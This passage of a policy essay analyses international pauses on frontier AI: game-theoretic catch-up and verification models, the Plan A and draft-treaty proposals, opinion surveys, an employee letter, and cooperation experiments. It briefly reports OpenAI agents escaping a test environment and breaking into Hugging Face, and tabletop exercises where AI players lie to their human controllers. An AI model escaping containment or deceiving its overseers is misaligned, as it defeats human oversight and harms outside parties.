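This argument treats victory as a prize, but a state that wins an unsafe race may lose control of what it has built. Even when the winner takes everything, as in the first row of the table, a mutual pause is stable once C reaches 1.6. Minimising worst-case regret can also favour pausing. For the equal rivals in that row, with C at 5, racing against a paused rival loses 0.42 in expected score compared with pausing, while pausing against a racing rival loses only 0.11 compared with racing. Pausing therefore has the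 smaller worst-case regret. This reply will not persuade a government that thinks the danger is negligible.

Cooperation does not always depend on the two sides meeting again and again. A single round is enough if the other side has a good chance of discovering a secret programme before it succeeds and can then respond. Large data centres and chip factories are hard to hide, so limits on hardware are easier to check than limits on research. Opponents correctly point out that better algorithms can get around a limit on computing power, which makes the time available for a response crucial.

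### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models that time for a leading country and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up methods the leader has already developed. Its speed is

a + δ · gap

where a is the speed of its own research and δ is the share of the capability gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts when the gap is G, the follower draws level after

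T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a)

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind, and diffusion supplies 81 per cent of its progress at the start. Once the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy and must rely on its own slower research. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

Gan's 81 per cent follows from the AI Futures Project's estimates of the catch-up time and the follower's lag, not from a measurement. The project puts the lag at four to eight months. If the follower relied only on its own research, it would catch up in six months.

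The leader's 12 months of safety also provide much of the benefit of a pause, as the table shows. It gives the chance of catastrophe in either country under several policies. In one column, the first country to develop AI that surpasses human experts in every field somehow ends the danger from the other. In the last column, the other country continues until it also develops such AI, with its own risks.

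| Policy | First arrival ends the danger | Both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| The leader obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| The leader must do research with older models | 87% | 97% |
| The leader limits research to 5% of its computing power and gives safety 25% | 41% | 86% |

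A joint pause of 12 months would lower the risk to 27 per cent in the optimistic column, barely lower than if the leader paused alone. An agreement helps mainly by letting the countries stop for longer. But even a two-year joint pause achieves little if the follower later completes its own programme with weaker safety work. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate.

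Some domestic rules increase the danger when a rival is racing. A monthly ceiling, like the one Gan studied in the paper on development deadlines, lowers the danger from the leader's own systems from 75 to 65 per cent when there is no rival, but with a rival racing it raises the danger from both countries from 80 to 97 per cent. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most capable and most dangerous. The follower then almost catches up, and two very dangerous programmes run for longer. The rule that makes researchers use older models has the same problem.

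Limiting the leader's research share throughout spreads the delay over the earlier, safer stages. Much of the improvement in the table's last row also comes from spending more on safety. The two rules that backfire are examples of the second-best problem.

The leader can also try to slow the follower. Halving the rate of diffusion, for instance by better protecting the leader's methods, would add 2.9 months to the catch-up time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip restrictions might, would add 1.3 months. Gan doesn't model what either measure would cost or whether it could succeed.

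### The agreement clock

Suppose the two countries agree to pause, but each can secretly advance. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether the other pauses or advances, so both advance and get 1.0.

Inspectors can change that. They discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and the discovery is useful only if it comes within the response window w. The chance that it does is 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts its own programme, and the cheating country gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops paying once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 per cent, because

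0.32 · 1.0 + 0.68 · 3.2 ≈ 2.5

This requires mw to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 discoveries a month. Dividing 0.383 by that rate gives a critical response window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from cooperating.

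At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, the time the follower needs to catch up. Both countries' AI then stops improving, but their computing power still doubles every six months, which doubles their research capacity every year. A secret programme that begins one year into the pause needs 8.61 months to catch up, and one that begins after two years needs 5.74. The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

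| Change to Gan's example | Last month at which both would still agree to pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries must do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |

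Equal safety research helps by making the joint pause safer. Gan lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which raises the payoff and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. The example stops applying at 31.8 months, because a state that cheated later could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that research and policy in the next few years could make verification cheaper and ease states' worries about security. In Gan's example, that work could add a year to the pause.

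The payoffs are assumptions, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Gan also assumes less danger here than in the rest of the paper. When Gan uses the 80 per cent chance of catastrophe from the racing scenario, the leader at first prefers to stay paused even after catching its rival cheating, because a race would be too dangerous. Its threat to restart therefore isn't credible. At that level of danger, an agreement works only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race more survivable, until month 10.4. If the danger is much lower, the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement fails almost at once.

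Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. Yet if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the final level of capability first. The specific dates are therefore not very reliable. The shrinking window is a more reliable result, because it follows from the growth of computing power and holds in every variation Gan tries. The actual growth rate of computing power and the actual lag between rivals have to be measured.

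Deterrence is also a modest goal. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time.

Gan's results count against Bostrom's view that a pause between the United States and China would be most promising if their projects were about equally advanced. If the countries are level, one that secretly advances takes the lead immediately, and the other has time to respond only if the cheating country must build a large lead before it can benefit. No agreement works at the assumed cost of monitoring if a six-month lead is decisive, but the countries will keep pausing until month 12.4 if the cheating country needs a 12-month lead. Equality may still make an agreement easier to negotiate, since neither side gives up an advantage.

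### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed proposal for such an agreement. The proposal is presented as a scenario called Plan A, which is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

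In Gan's account, the two countries reach agreement in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, says the countries would raise a shared ceiling on capability in the early 2030s, always at the same rate. During the pause they would set huge numbers of expert-level AIs to work on making superintelligence safe, inside data centres built to stop them escaping. The post allows about ten years for this, though it too suggests the work might finish around 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, adds that the pause may continue indefinitely if the safety problem remains unsolved.

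A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. But in that example, the follower can devote its whole research programme to cheating, and its computing power keeps doubling. Under Plan A, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect, so a cheat would have only the chips it had managed to hide.

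The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that the hidden 1.5 per cent would take more than a decade to give anyone a decisive advantage. A rough calculation using Gan's equations gives a similar answer, though it appears in neither source. If a hidden project started level with the leader but had only 1.5 per cent of its computing power, and could not add to that or copy from anyone, it would need about 12 years to make the progress that the leader makes in its first 12 months at full speed. If the project's computing power doubled every six months, it would need just over three years. Controlling new chips therefore delays a hidden project more than finding the last few old ones.

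The estimate is sensitive to how much stays hidden. Four times as many hidden chips would cut it from 12 years to six. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Plan A also makes research more transparent, which could help a hidden project copy it. Gan took the model's main inputs from the AI Futures Project, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it looks.

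A government could also break the agreement openly and put all the accumulated chips and expert-level AIs to work at once. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that this could cause a much faster jump to superintelligence than would have happened without the plan. Someone who already thinks extinction is 99 per cent likely has little to lose by accepting that risk, but the plan could make things much worse if progress would otherwise have been slower and the chance of extinction only 10 per cent.

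The proposed safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would work only while China kept sending them encrypted messages. If China detected a breach, it could disable the chips by stopping the messages. The arrangement is meant to deter both sides.

This is a harsher penalty than the one in Gan's game, where a cheat whose programme is discovered still gets the payoff of 1.0 from an ordinary race. If that payoff were zero (a value invented for illustration), the critical window would shrink to about 4.4 months, and on Gan's catch-up figures the agreement would last until about month 30 instead of 18.9. But the arrangement requires each government to let its rival shut down its most valuable industry, and a false alarm, which Gan's game leaves out, could trigger the shutdown.

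### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe, published a draft treaty in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would stop development well before the level at which Plan A pauses. The halt would last until the dangers had passed, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

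The treaty would limit how many arithmetic operations developers can use to train a model. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require American and Chinese inspectors to approve any run above 10²². The ban would cover a repeat of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Further training of existing models could use at most 10²³ operations.

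Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, even at full capacity, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so anyone trying to cheat would need many clusters or a long time.

Those limits would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a legal training run could match one that takes 243 times as much computation today. They would therefore also ban research that advances general AI or undermines verification, while allowing specialised uses such as self-driving cars. To enforce the ban, they propose interviews with researchers, ordinary intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. They believe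 enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

Each year the treaty depends more on checking what thousands of people think about, which is much harder than counting chips. Plan A has the same weakness in principle but is meant to finish before the weakness becomes serious. *A short summary of AI 2040* argues that an agreement to halt permanently would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that a longer halt would give secret projects more time to succeed.

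In return, the treaty gives its members more warning. A government that breaks a pause at the level of top human experts already has machines that can do its research, while one that breaks the treaty would first have to build them. Scher and colleagues argue that once dangerous systems exist, inspectors must control how people run them as well as how they train new ones. In Gan's terms, an early halt increases the distance that a cheat must cover, and so should lengthen the response window. The drawback is that nobody would have expert-level AI to help with safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt that such help would be reliable anyway, while Plan A depends on it.

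They also consider destroying existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, instead of being able to restart at once. They decide against it to preserve the uses of current AI and make the treaty easier to accept. They admit that no government is yet willing to sign even the milder version.

Other countries would have to join the pause, willingly or under pressure. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They propose starting with export controls and sanctions against states that refuse to join, then disrupting those states' projects if necessary.

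An executive council, at first consisting of the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. The head of its technical body could tighten limits immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days without the council's approval. Any member could block a proposal to relax the limits, which would keep the most optimistic member from doing so alone but leave the most pessimistic in control of when development resumes. If the council grew to five members, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of opposing a safe restart, at least one would block it 41 per cent of the time.

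## Surveys, laboratory games and exercises

In a model of rivalry, the modeller decides how much each side values victory and survival. Researchers can also ask people what they want, or watch how they behave in a game or role-playing exercise about a shared danger. People are unlikely to agree on how long a delay should be, because some would lose far more than others by waiting.

### Who gains from waiting

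Bostrom's basic formula gives a different answer for each life expectancy. The table applies it to people with 10, 40 and 60 years left, assuming that each has a constant chance of dying every year and that safety work cuts the risk by 20 per cent a year. The figures do not appear in his paper.

| Years left to live | Best delay if the starting risk is 20% | If it is 50% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
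| 10 | 0 | 2.2 years | 4.3 years |
| 40 | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 4.9 years | 9.0 years | 11.1 years |

For a person with ten years left, an immediate launch is best at any risk below about 31 per cent. That person also loses more when the date suits somebody else. In the 20 per cent case, they lose 318 of their 1,120 expected years if the launch is delayed by 4.9 years to suit a person with 60 years left, who would lose only 88 of 1,208 from an immediate launch. A planner who adds up everyone's expected years therefore leans towards the date that suits the old. A majority vote takes no account of how much each voter loses, and most of the world's people are young.

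In the formula, serious illness has the same effect as old age because it shortens the time left. Poverty also shortens it, on average. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom argues that this doesn't fully make up for their lower life expectancy. Poor people may also have more to gain from a better life after the launch, though this affects the best delay only if they discount the future. With a discount rate of 3 per cent and 40 years left, the best delay is 3.7 years for someone whose life would become no better and 0.7 years for someone whose life would become four times as good.

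Many planners give extra weight to the worst off, and Bostrom finds that this usually favours an earlier launch. The main exception is a view he calls the "full cup", which holds that dying before about 70 is bad but living far past 70 is not much better than reaching it. That view favours the young and makes the best delay significantly longer. Bostrom rejects it because old people now live with illness and loneliness that superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance.

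Concern for relatives brings people's preferred launch dates closer together. For example, if the starting risk is 20 per cent and a grandparent with 10 years left gives equal weight to their own life and that of a grandchild with 60 years left, the best choice under the formula is still an immediate launch, though only just. With two such grandchildren, the best delay is about a year.

People's stated preferences may not match these results. Bostrom points out that people may disagree about how risky AGI is or how good life would be afterwards, care about future generations, misjudge their own interests, or tell a pollster what sounds respectable. Beliefs about the risk can matter more than age. For someone with 40 years left, raising the starting risk from 20 to 80 per cent adds 6.2 years to the best delay, which is more than the gap between the oldest and youngest person in the table's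 first column.

### What the public says

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent said the pace was "about right" and 8 per cent said it was "too slow". Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports that 70 per cent of people under 30 and 60 per cent of people aged 60 or over answered "too fast", as did 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans.

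The age gap is in the direction that life expectancy predicts, but it is small. Under Bostrom's formula, the best delay for someone with 20 years left and a starting risk of 20 per cent is about half a year, yet most older Americans already think AI is moving too fast. The gap between the parties is more than twice the age gap, although Democrats don't have many more years to live than Republicans. Beliefs about AI, and about the politicians who promote it, probably influence the answers more than self-interest does.

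Pointer writes that 70 per cent of the under-30s think the technology "should be slowed", which goes beyond the question of whether AI is developing too fast. A respondent could dislike the pace and still oppose a slowdown, for example because China would not join it. In the pollsters' own summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) describes the finding as wariness about the pace of development in the United States, so it is weak evidence about support for a worldwide pause.

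About eight in ten respondents called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half said so about competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so nobody had to choose between a slowdown and an American lead. The concerns behind the answers also vary. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Los Angeles Times that his main fear was losing his job, and described self-driving trucks on the motorway all day. A pause just before superintelligence would not protect his job, since driverless trucks need far less capable AI.

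CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Sixty-four per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent supported fast development with little regulation. Later in October, the institute published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

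That 64 per cent combines people who would allow superintelligence once it is proven safe with people who would never allow it. The condition has no time limit, and respondents did not have to consider how many people would die of curable diseases during the wait, or what would happen if another country went ahead. Bostrom's average person would launch at a risk of about 10 per cent, which is too high to count as proven safe. Most of the 64 per cent are therefore asking for a much longer pause than his ideal one, or have not thought about how long a pause should last.

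Surveys in other countries are hard to compare with these. In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60 per cent favoured banning the development of AI smarter than humans. The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries asked how people felt about AI rather than how fast it should be developed. In the median country, 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 16 per cent were more excited.

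The most relevant comparison for an agreement between the United States and China comes from a 2024 Ipsos survey, in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos's online panel in China is more urban and better educated than the country's population, and people who like AI products may still fear superintelligence. But if the difference is close to that large, China's leaders are under less public pressure to slow AI development than America's leaders are.

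### What AI researchers say

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences. Its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 replies after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

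Respondents chose which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Thirty-four per cent chose a faster pace than now, 29 per cent the current pace, and 34 per cent a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5 to 9 per cent since the previous survey. That survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), also found researchers divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

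In the earlier survey, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. The question was therefore, in effect, about an ideal slowdown, without the problem of rivals pulling ahead. Even then, only about a third of the researchers wanted one.

Yet in the survey from December 2024, the same researchers put the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at 18.3 per cent on average, with a median of 10 per cent. Under Bostrom's basic formula, the best delay for the average person is 2.8 years if the starting risk is 18.3 per cent, but only five weeks if it is 10 per cent. The comparison is loose, because the researchers were estimating the danger from all future AI and not from a launch today. But it does show that people can take the risk seriously and still disagree about a pause without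 being inconsistent.

The wording of a question has large effects even on experts' answers. When AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2042. When it asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. The two questions seem to describe nearly the same event, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Portfolio also describes a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words.

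People who disagree about when to pause can still agree on a conditional pause if the condition is vague. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for joint pauses by AI developers, cites a survey of 51 experts, of whom 93 per cent thought that AGI companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Almost anybody can agree with that, since each respondent decides what "sufficiently" means. Support would fall if the question specified a test and a pass mark.

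The newest survey of researchers is the weakest. From 1 to 9 October 2026, Cybernews, a technology news site, ran an online survey of 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop them, apparently from the same survey. Both can be true, because the second figure includes people who wanted to stop the systems, but a reader comparing only the two figures would think that opinion had shifted.

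In the Cybernews survey, 30 per cent thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third thought it somewhat plausible. But nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. The sample is small, and Cybernews and AI Impacts asked different questions, so the results are not good evidence that researchers have become more supportive of a slowdown since 2024.

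Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts survey, since those companies publish less than they used to. Their views may differ from those of academics. Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from both groups in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. The interviewees also disagreed about what to do, and some thought certain remedies could be worse than the problem.

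### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Company staff stated their own position on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A user of the code-sharing site GitHub copied the list of signatures that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The list had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and Carlsmith both signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Of the signatories, 267 withheld their names.

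The signatories warn that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and that the world may need "the option to buy time". They ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing the whole frontier, a request the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

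The AI workers don't ask anyone to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause". Some do, such as an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who would press a magic button to slow capabilities worldwide today, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, wants a plan in case a slowdown becomes necessary. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a podcast that companies may have to pace development so that society has time to adapt.

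Critics replied that the signatories were asking the government to stop work they could stop doing themselves. But a person can sensibly refuse to stop alone while hoping that everyone stops together, because if one company's researchers stopped, rivals would catch up in months. Roussel and colleagues call that situation Trust. The criticism does have some force against the most senior signatories. As The AI Daily Brief points out, founders and chief scientists could have proposed a date, draft criteria or a coalition.

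Others suspected that established companies wanted rules that would keep out competitors, or asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The question about China is more serious, and the signatories answer it with the word "international". Nate Soares, who has long advocated halting superintelligence, had the opposite complaint, that the text was still far from candid about the danger.

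The letter is evidence that many people who build these systems want to be able to slow development together. It doesn't show what share of them do, because colleagues who disagreed had nothing to sign. Signing also didn't commit anyone to a particular trigger, length of pause or degree of inspection, so two signatories could disagree about every actual proposal.

### The American and Chinese governments

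The Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. His administration has preferred a voluntary accord with the companies. The lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI want more, and in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) they call on the companies to coordinate their pace until safety research has progressed. They think coordination is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, but state lawmakers have no power to make an agreement with China.

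China's main statement of principles, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, says that AI should always remain under human control and supports testing systems according to their level of risk, but it does not propose slowing development. It also opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold back other countries' AI, a clear reference to American restrictions on chips. According to The AI Daily Brief, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" the day before the Pacing the Frontier letter, after Washington threatened sanctions over the copying of American models.

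China therefore asks for equal access to the technology, while Trump asks to stay ahead. An agreement that froze both countries where they are would preserve the American lead that China objects to, and one that let China catch up first would end the lead that Trump wants to keep.

Trump's objection is still conditional. Refusing to slow down because China would pull ahead leaves open what he would do if China verifiably stopped. Gan and Roussel's team both make cooperation depend on that response, which is rarely clear from public statements. A government that would accept a mutual pause has reason to hide its willingness, since admitting it early weakens its bargaining position. One that would never accept a pause can still talk about safety without giving anything up. The declared positions are therefore stronger evidence against an agreement in the near future than against one after a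 serious accident.

### Laboratory games about a shared catastrophe

Experiments can test conditional cooperation directly, because the players have to act. The best-known are about climate change. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues divided 180 students into 30 groups of six. Each student received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. A group needed €120, an average of €20 per member. If it fell short, there was a known chance that every member would lose all the money they had kept.

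| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Expected money for a student who pays nothing in a group that falls short | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

A student who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20 for certain. With a 10 per cent chance of loss, paying nothing was worth €36 on average, so the groups were right to let the target go. With a 90 per cent chance, everyone was better off if the group succeeded, and no student could gain by withholding money needed to reach the target. Half the groups still failed, most of them narrowly. Students who expect others to make up the difference can all wait until too few rounds are left to reach the target.

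This is discouraging for a pause, because the conditions were in some ways favorable to cooperation. The students knew the target, the size of the loss and its probability, and they could see what the others paid. In later experiments by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues (2011), groups did worse when some members started out richer, and better when members could announce what they intended to pay. These announcements were not binding, so the improvement suggests that even unenforceable pledges have some value when players want to succeed but don't know what to expect from each other.

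*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, 2012) examined what happens when nobody knows where the danger begins. Forty groups of ten students played a game, with ten groups in each of four conditions. Each student could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and ten that cost €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before playing, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions.

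In one condition, the students knew the exact loss and threshold. In another, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and in the fourth, both were uncertain. Most groups avoided the catastrophe when they knew the threshold, and uncertainty about the loss made little difference. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed and the catastrophe became almost inevitable.

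The incentives explain why. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group is on course to reach it exactly, a student who withholds a single €1 chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by just one percentage point. The chip costs the student €1 but is worth only 20 cents to them, 15 cents from the lower risk and 5 cents from the payment. It is worth €2 to the whole group. Everyone would gain if everyone contributed, but each student does better by holding back, as in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

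Groups can avoid the catastrophe even when some uncertainty remains. In another experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in steps and found a fairly sharp dividing line. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide.

Developers and governments are in the wide-range condition, because nobody knows at what capability an AI system could escape control. The researchers in AI Impacts' survey disagree even about whether the danger is substantial. These experiments suggest that better estimates of how bad a catastrophe would be should do little for cooperation. Tests that showed roughly where the danger starts could do much more, if they were precise enough to bring the uncertainty below the dividing line.

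A treaty can set a limit even if nobody knows where the danger begins. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. But Barrett and Dannenberg's students could also propose a target, and they didn't keep to it when the threshold was unknown, because falling slightly short was unlikely to matter. An agreed limit deters people as a known threshold does only if there is a penalty for crossing it. Enforcement is therefore more important for AI than the success of some groups in these games suggests.

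An AI race differs from the climate games in other ways, and the most important differences make cooperation harder. Contributions in the climate games add up, so generous members can make up for a selfish one, but a single developer that refuses to stop may cause the catastrophe however careful the others are. A student who withholds money also gains only a few euros and no power over the group, whereas a state that refuses to stop may expect to dominate its rivals. But states can inspect, reward and punish each other, and they have far longer than ten rounds to build trust.

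The small stakes affect the size of the results more than their direction. Students who ignore a 10 per cent chance of losing €40 might not ignore a 10 per cent chance of dying. The comparison between known and uncertain thresholds can be generalised more safely, because the stakes were the same in both and the change in behaviour follows from the incentives. Ordinary participants may also be passable substitutes for leaders. Joshua Kertzer (2022) reviewed experiments that gave political elites and the general public the same choices, and found that the two groups usually responded in similar ways. But ministries, companies, parties and armed forces with different aims all shape a government's decision, and a group of six students does not reproduce that process.

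### Role-playing an AI race

Role-playing exercises try to include those conflicts. In Intelligence Rising, teams run governments and AI companies over several simulated years. They choose which technologies to develop, negotiate with each other, and deal with crises that facilitators introduce. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024), draws on 43 games played over four years.

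They report that races between the teams were destabilising, and that good outcomes depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often negotiated agreements but had trouble maintaining them. Rivals could steal or secretly develop what they had promised to forgo, so cybersecurity became unexpectedly important. Sudden crises could also change the course of a game, which fits the guess that a serious accident would change what governments are willing to accept.

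The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of a rapid race to superintelligence. Each player takes a role, such as the American president, the head of the leading company, the Chinese leadership or the AI systems. Because the AIs have their own player, an AI with its own goals can lie to the humans who think they control the race, a possibility that most models of rivalry leave out. The exercises helped the team write a more believable story and notice moves it would otherwise have missed.

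We can't estimate how likely a pause is from either set of exercises. The organisers did not randomly assign games to different rules and compare the results, as Barrett and Dannenberg did. The main findings from Intelligence Rising are patterns that the facilitators remember, and facilitators who worry about AI races may be more likely to remember the games that went wrong. The rules also partly determine the outcome. If the designers make superintelligence arrive within a few turns and give a large advantage to whoever gets there first, players will race, and the result will reflect those assumptions. The same objection would apply if all 43 games had ended in a treaty.

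The exercises can find weak points in a plan. If an agreement collapses among cooperative people in an afternoon because nobody had decided who could declare a violation, it needs more work before diplomats see it. An agreement that survives has passed only a mild test, because people who accept an invitation to such a game probably take the danger more seriously than the average official does, and they lose nothing if their country falls behind. Most available players are also from Western countries, so whoever plays the Chinese leadership is usually acting out a Western guess about what it wants.

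## Measurements of leads and of progress during a pause

Gan's results about how long a pause can last depend on the assumptions that the follower is six months behind and that computing power doubles every six months. Researchers have tried to measure both the lag and the doubling time. Published figures for the lag range from two to ten months, sometimes for the same model.

### How test scores become months

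To measure how many months one developer is behind another, researchers give both developers' models the same tests, combine the results into one score for each model, and find when the leader first reached the follower's current score. The research institute Epoch AI publishes such a score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, gets 150.

On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Three days later OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. American models had first passed 151.6 on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so Kimi was five months behind. But the scores are uncertain by several points. If Kimi counts as level with any model up to three points above it, the lag falls to two and a half months, because no American model beat it by more than that until 5 February. A third method divides the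 gap of 7.8 points by the usual rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes the lag 6.6 months. (The three calculations use Epoch's scores but are not Epoch's own.)

Epoch AI's published average has the same problem. It compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which only their developers control. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and estimated how long ago it would have matched the best model in the world. The open model counted as a match if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-scorings. The average lag was four months. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag was six months. At 14 points of progress a year, the average gap of 8 points is equivalent to a lag of nearly seven months.

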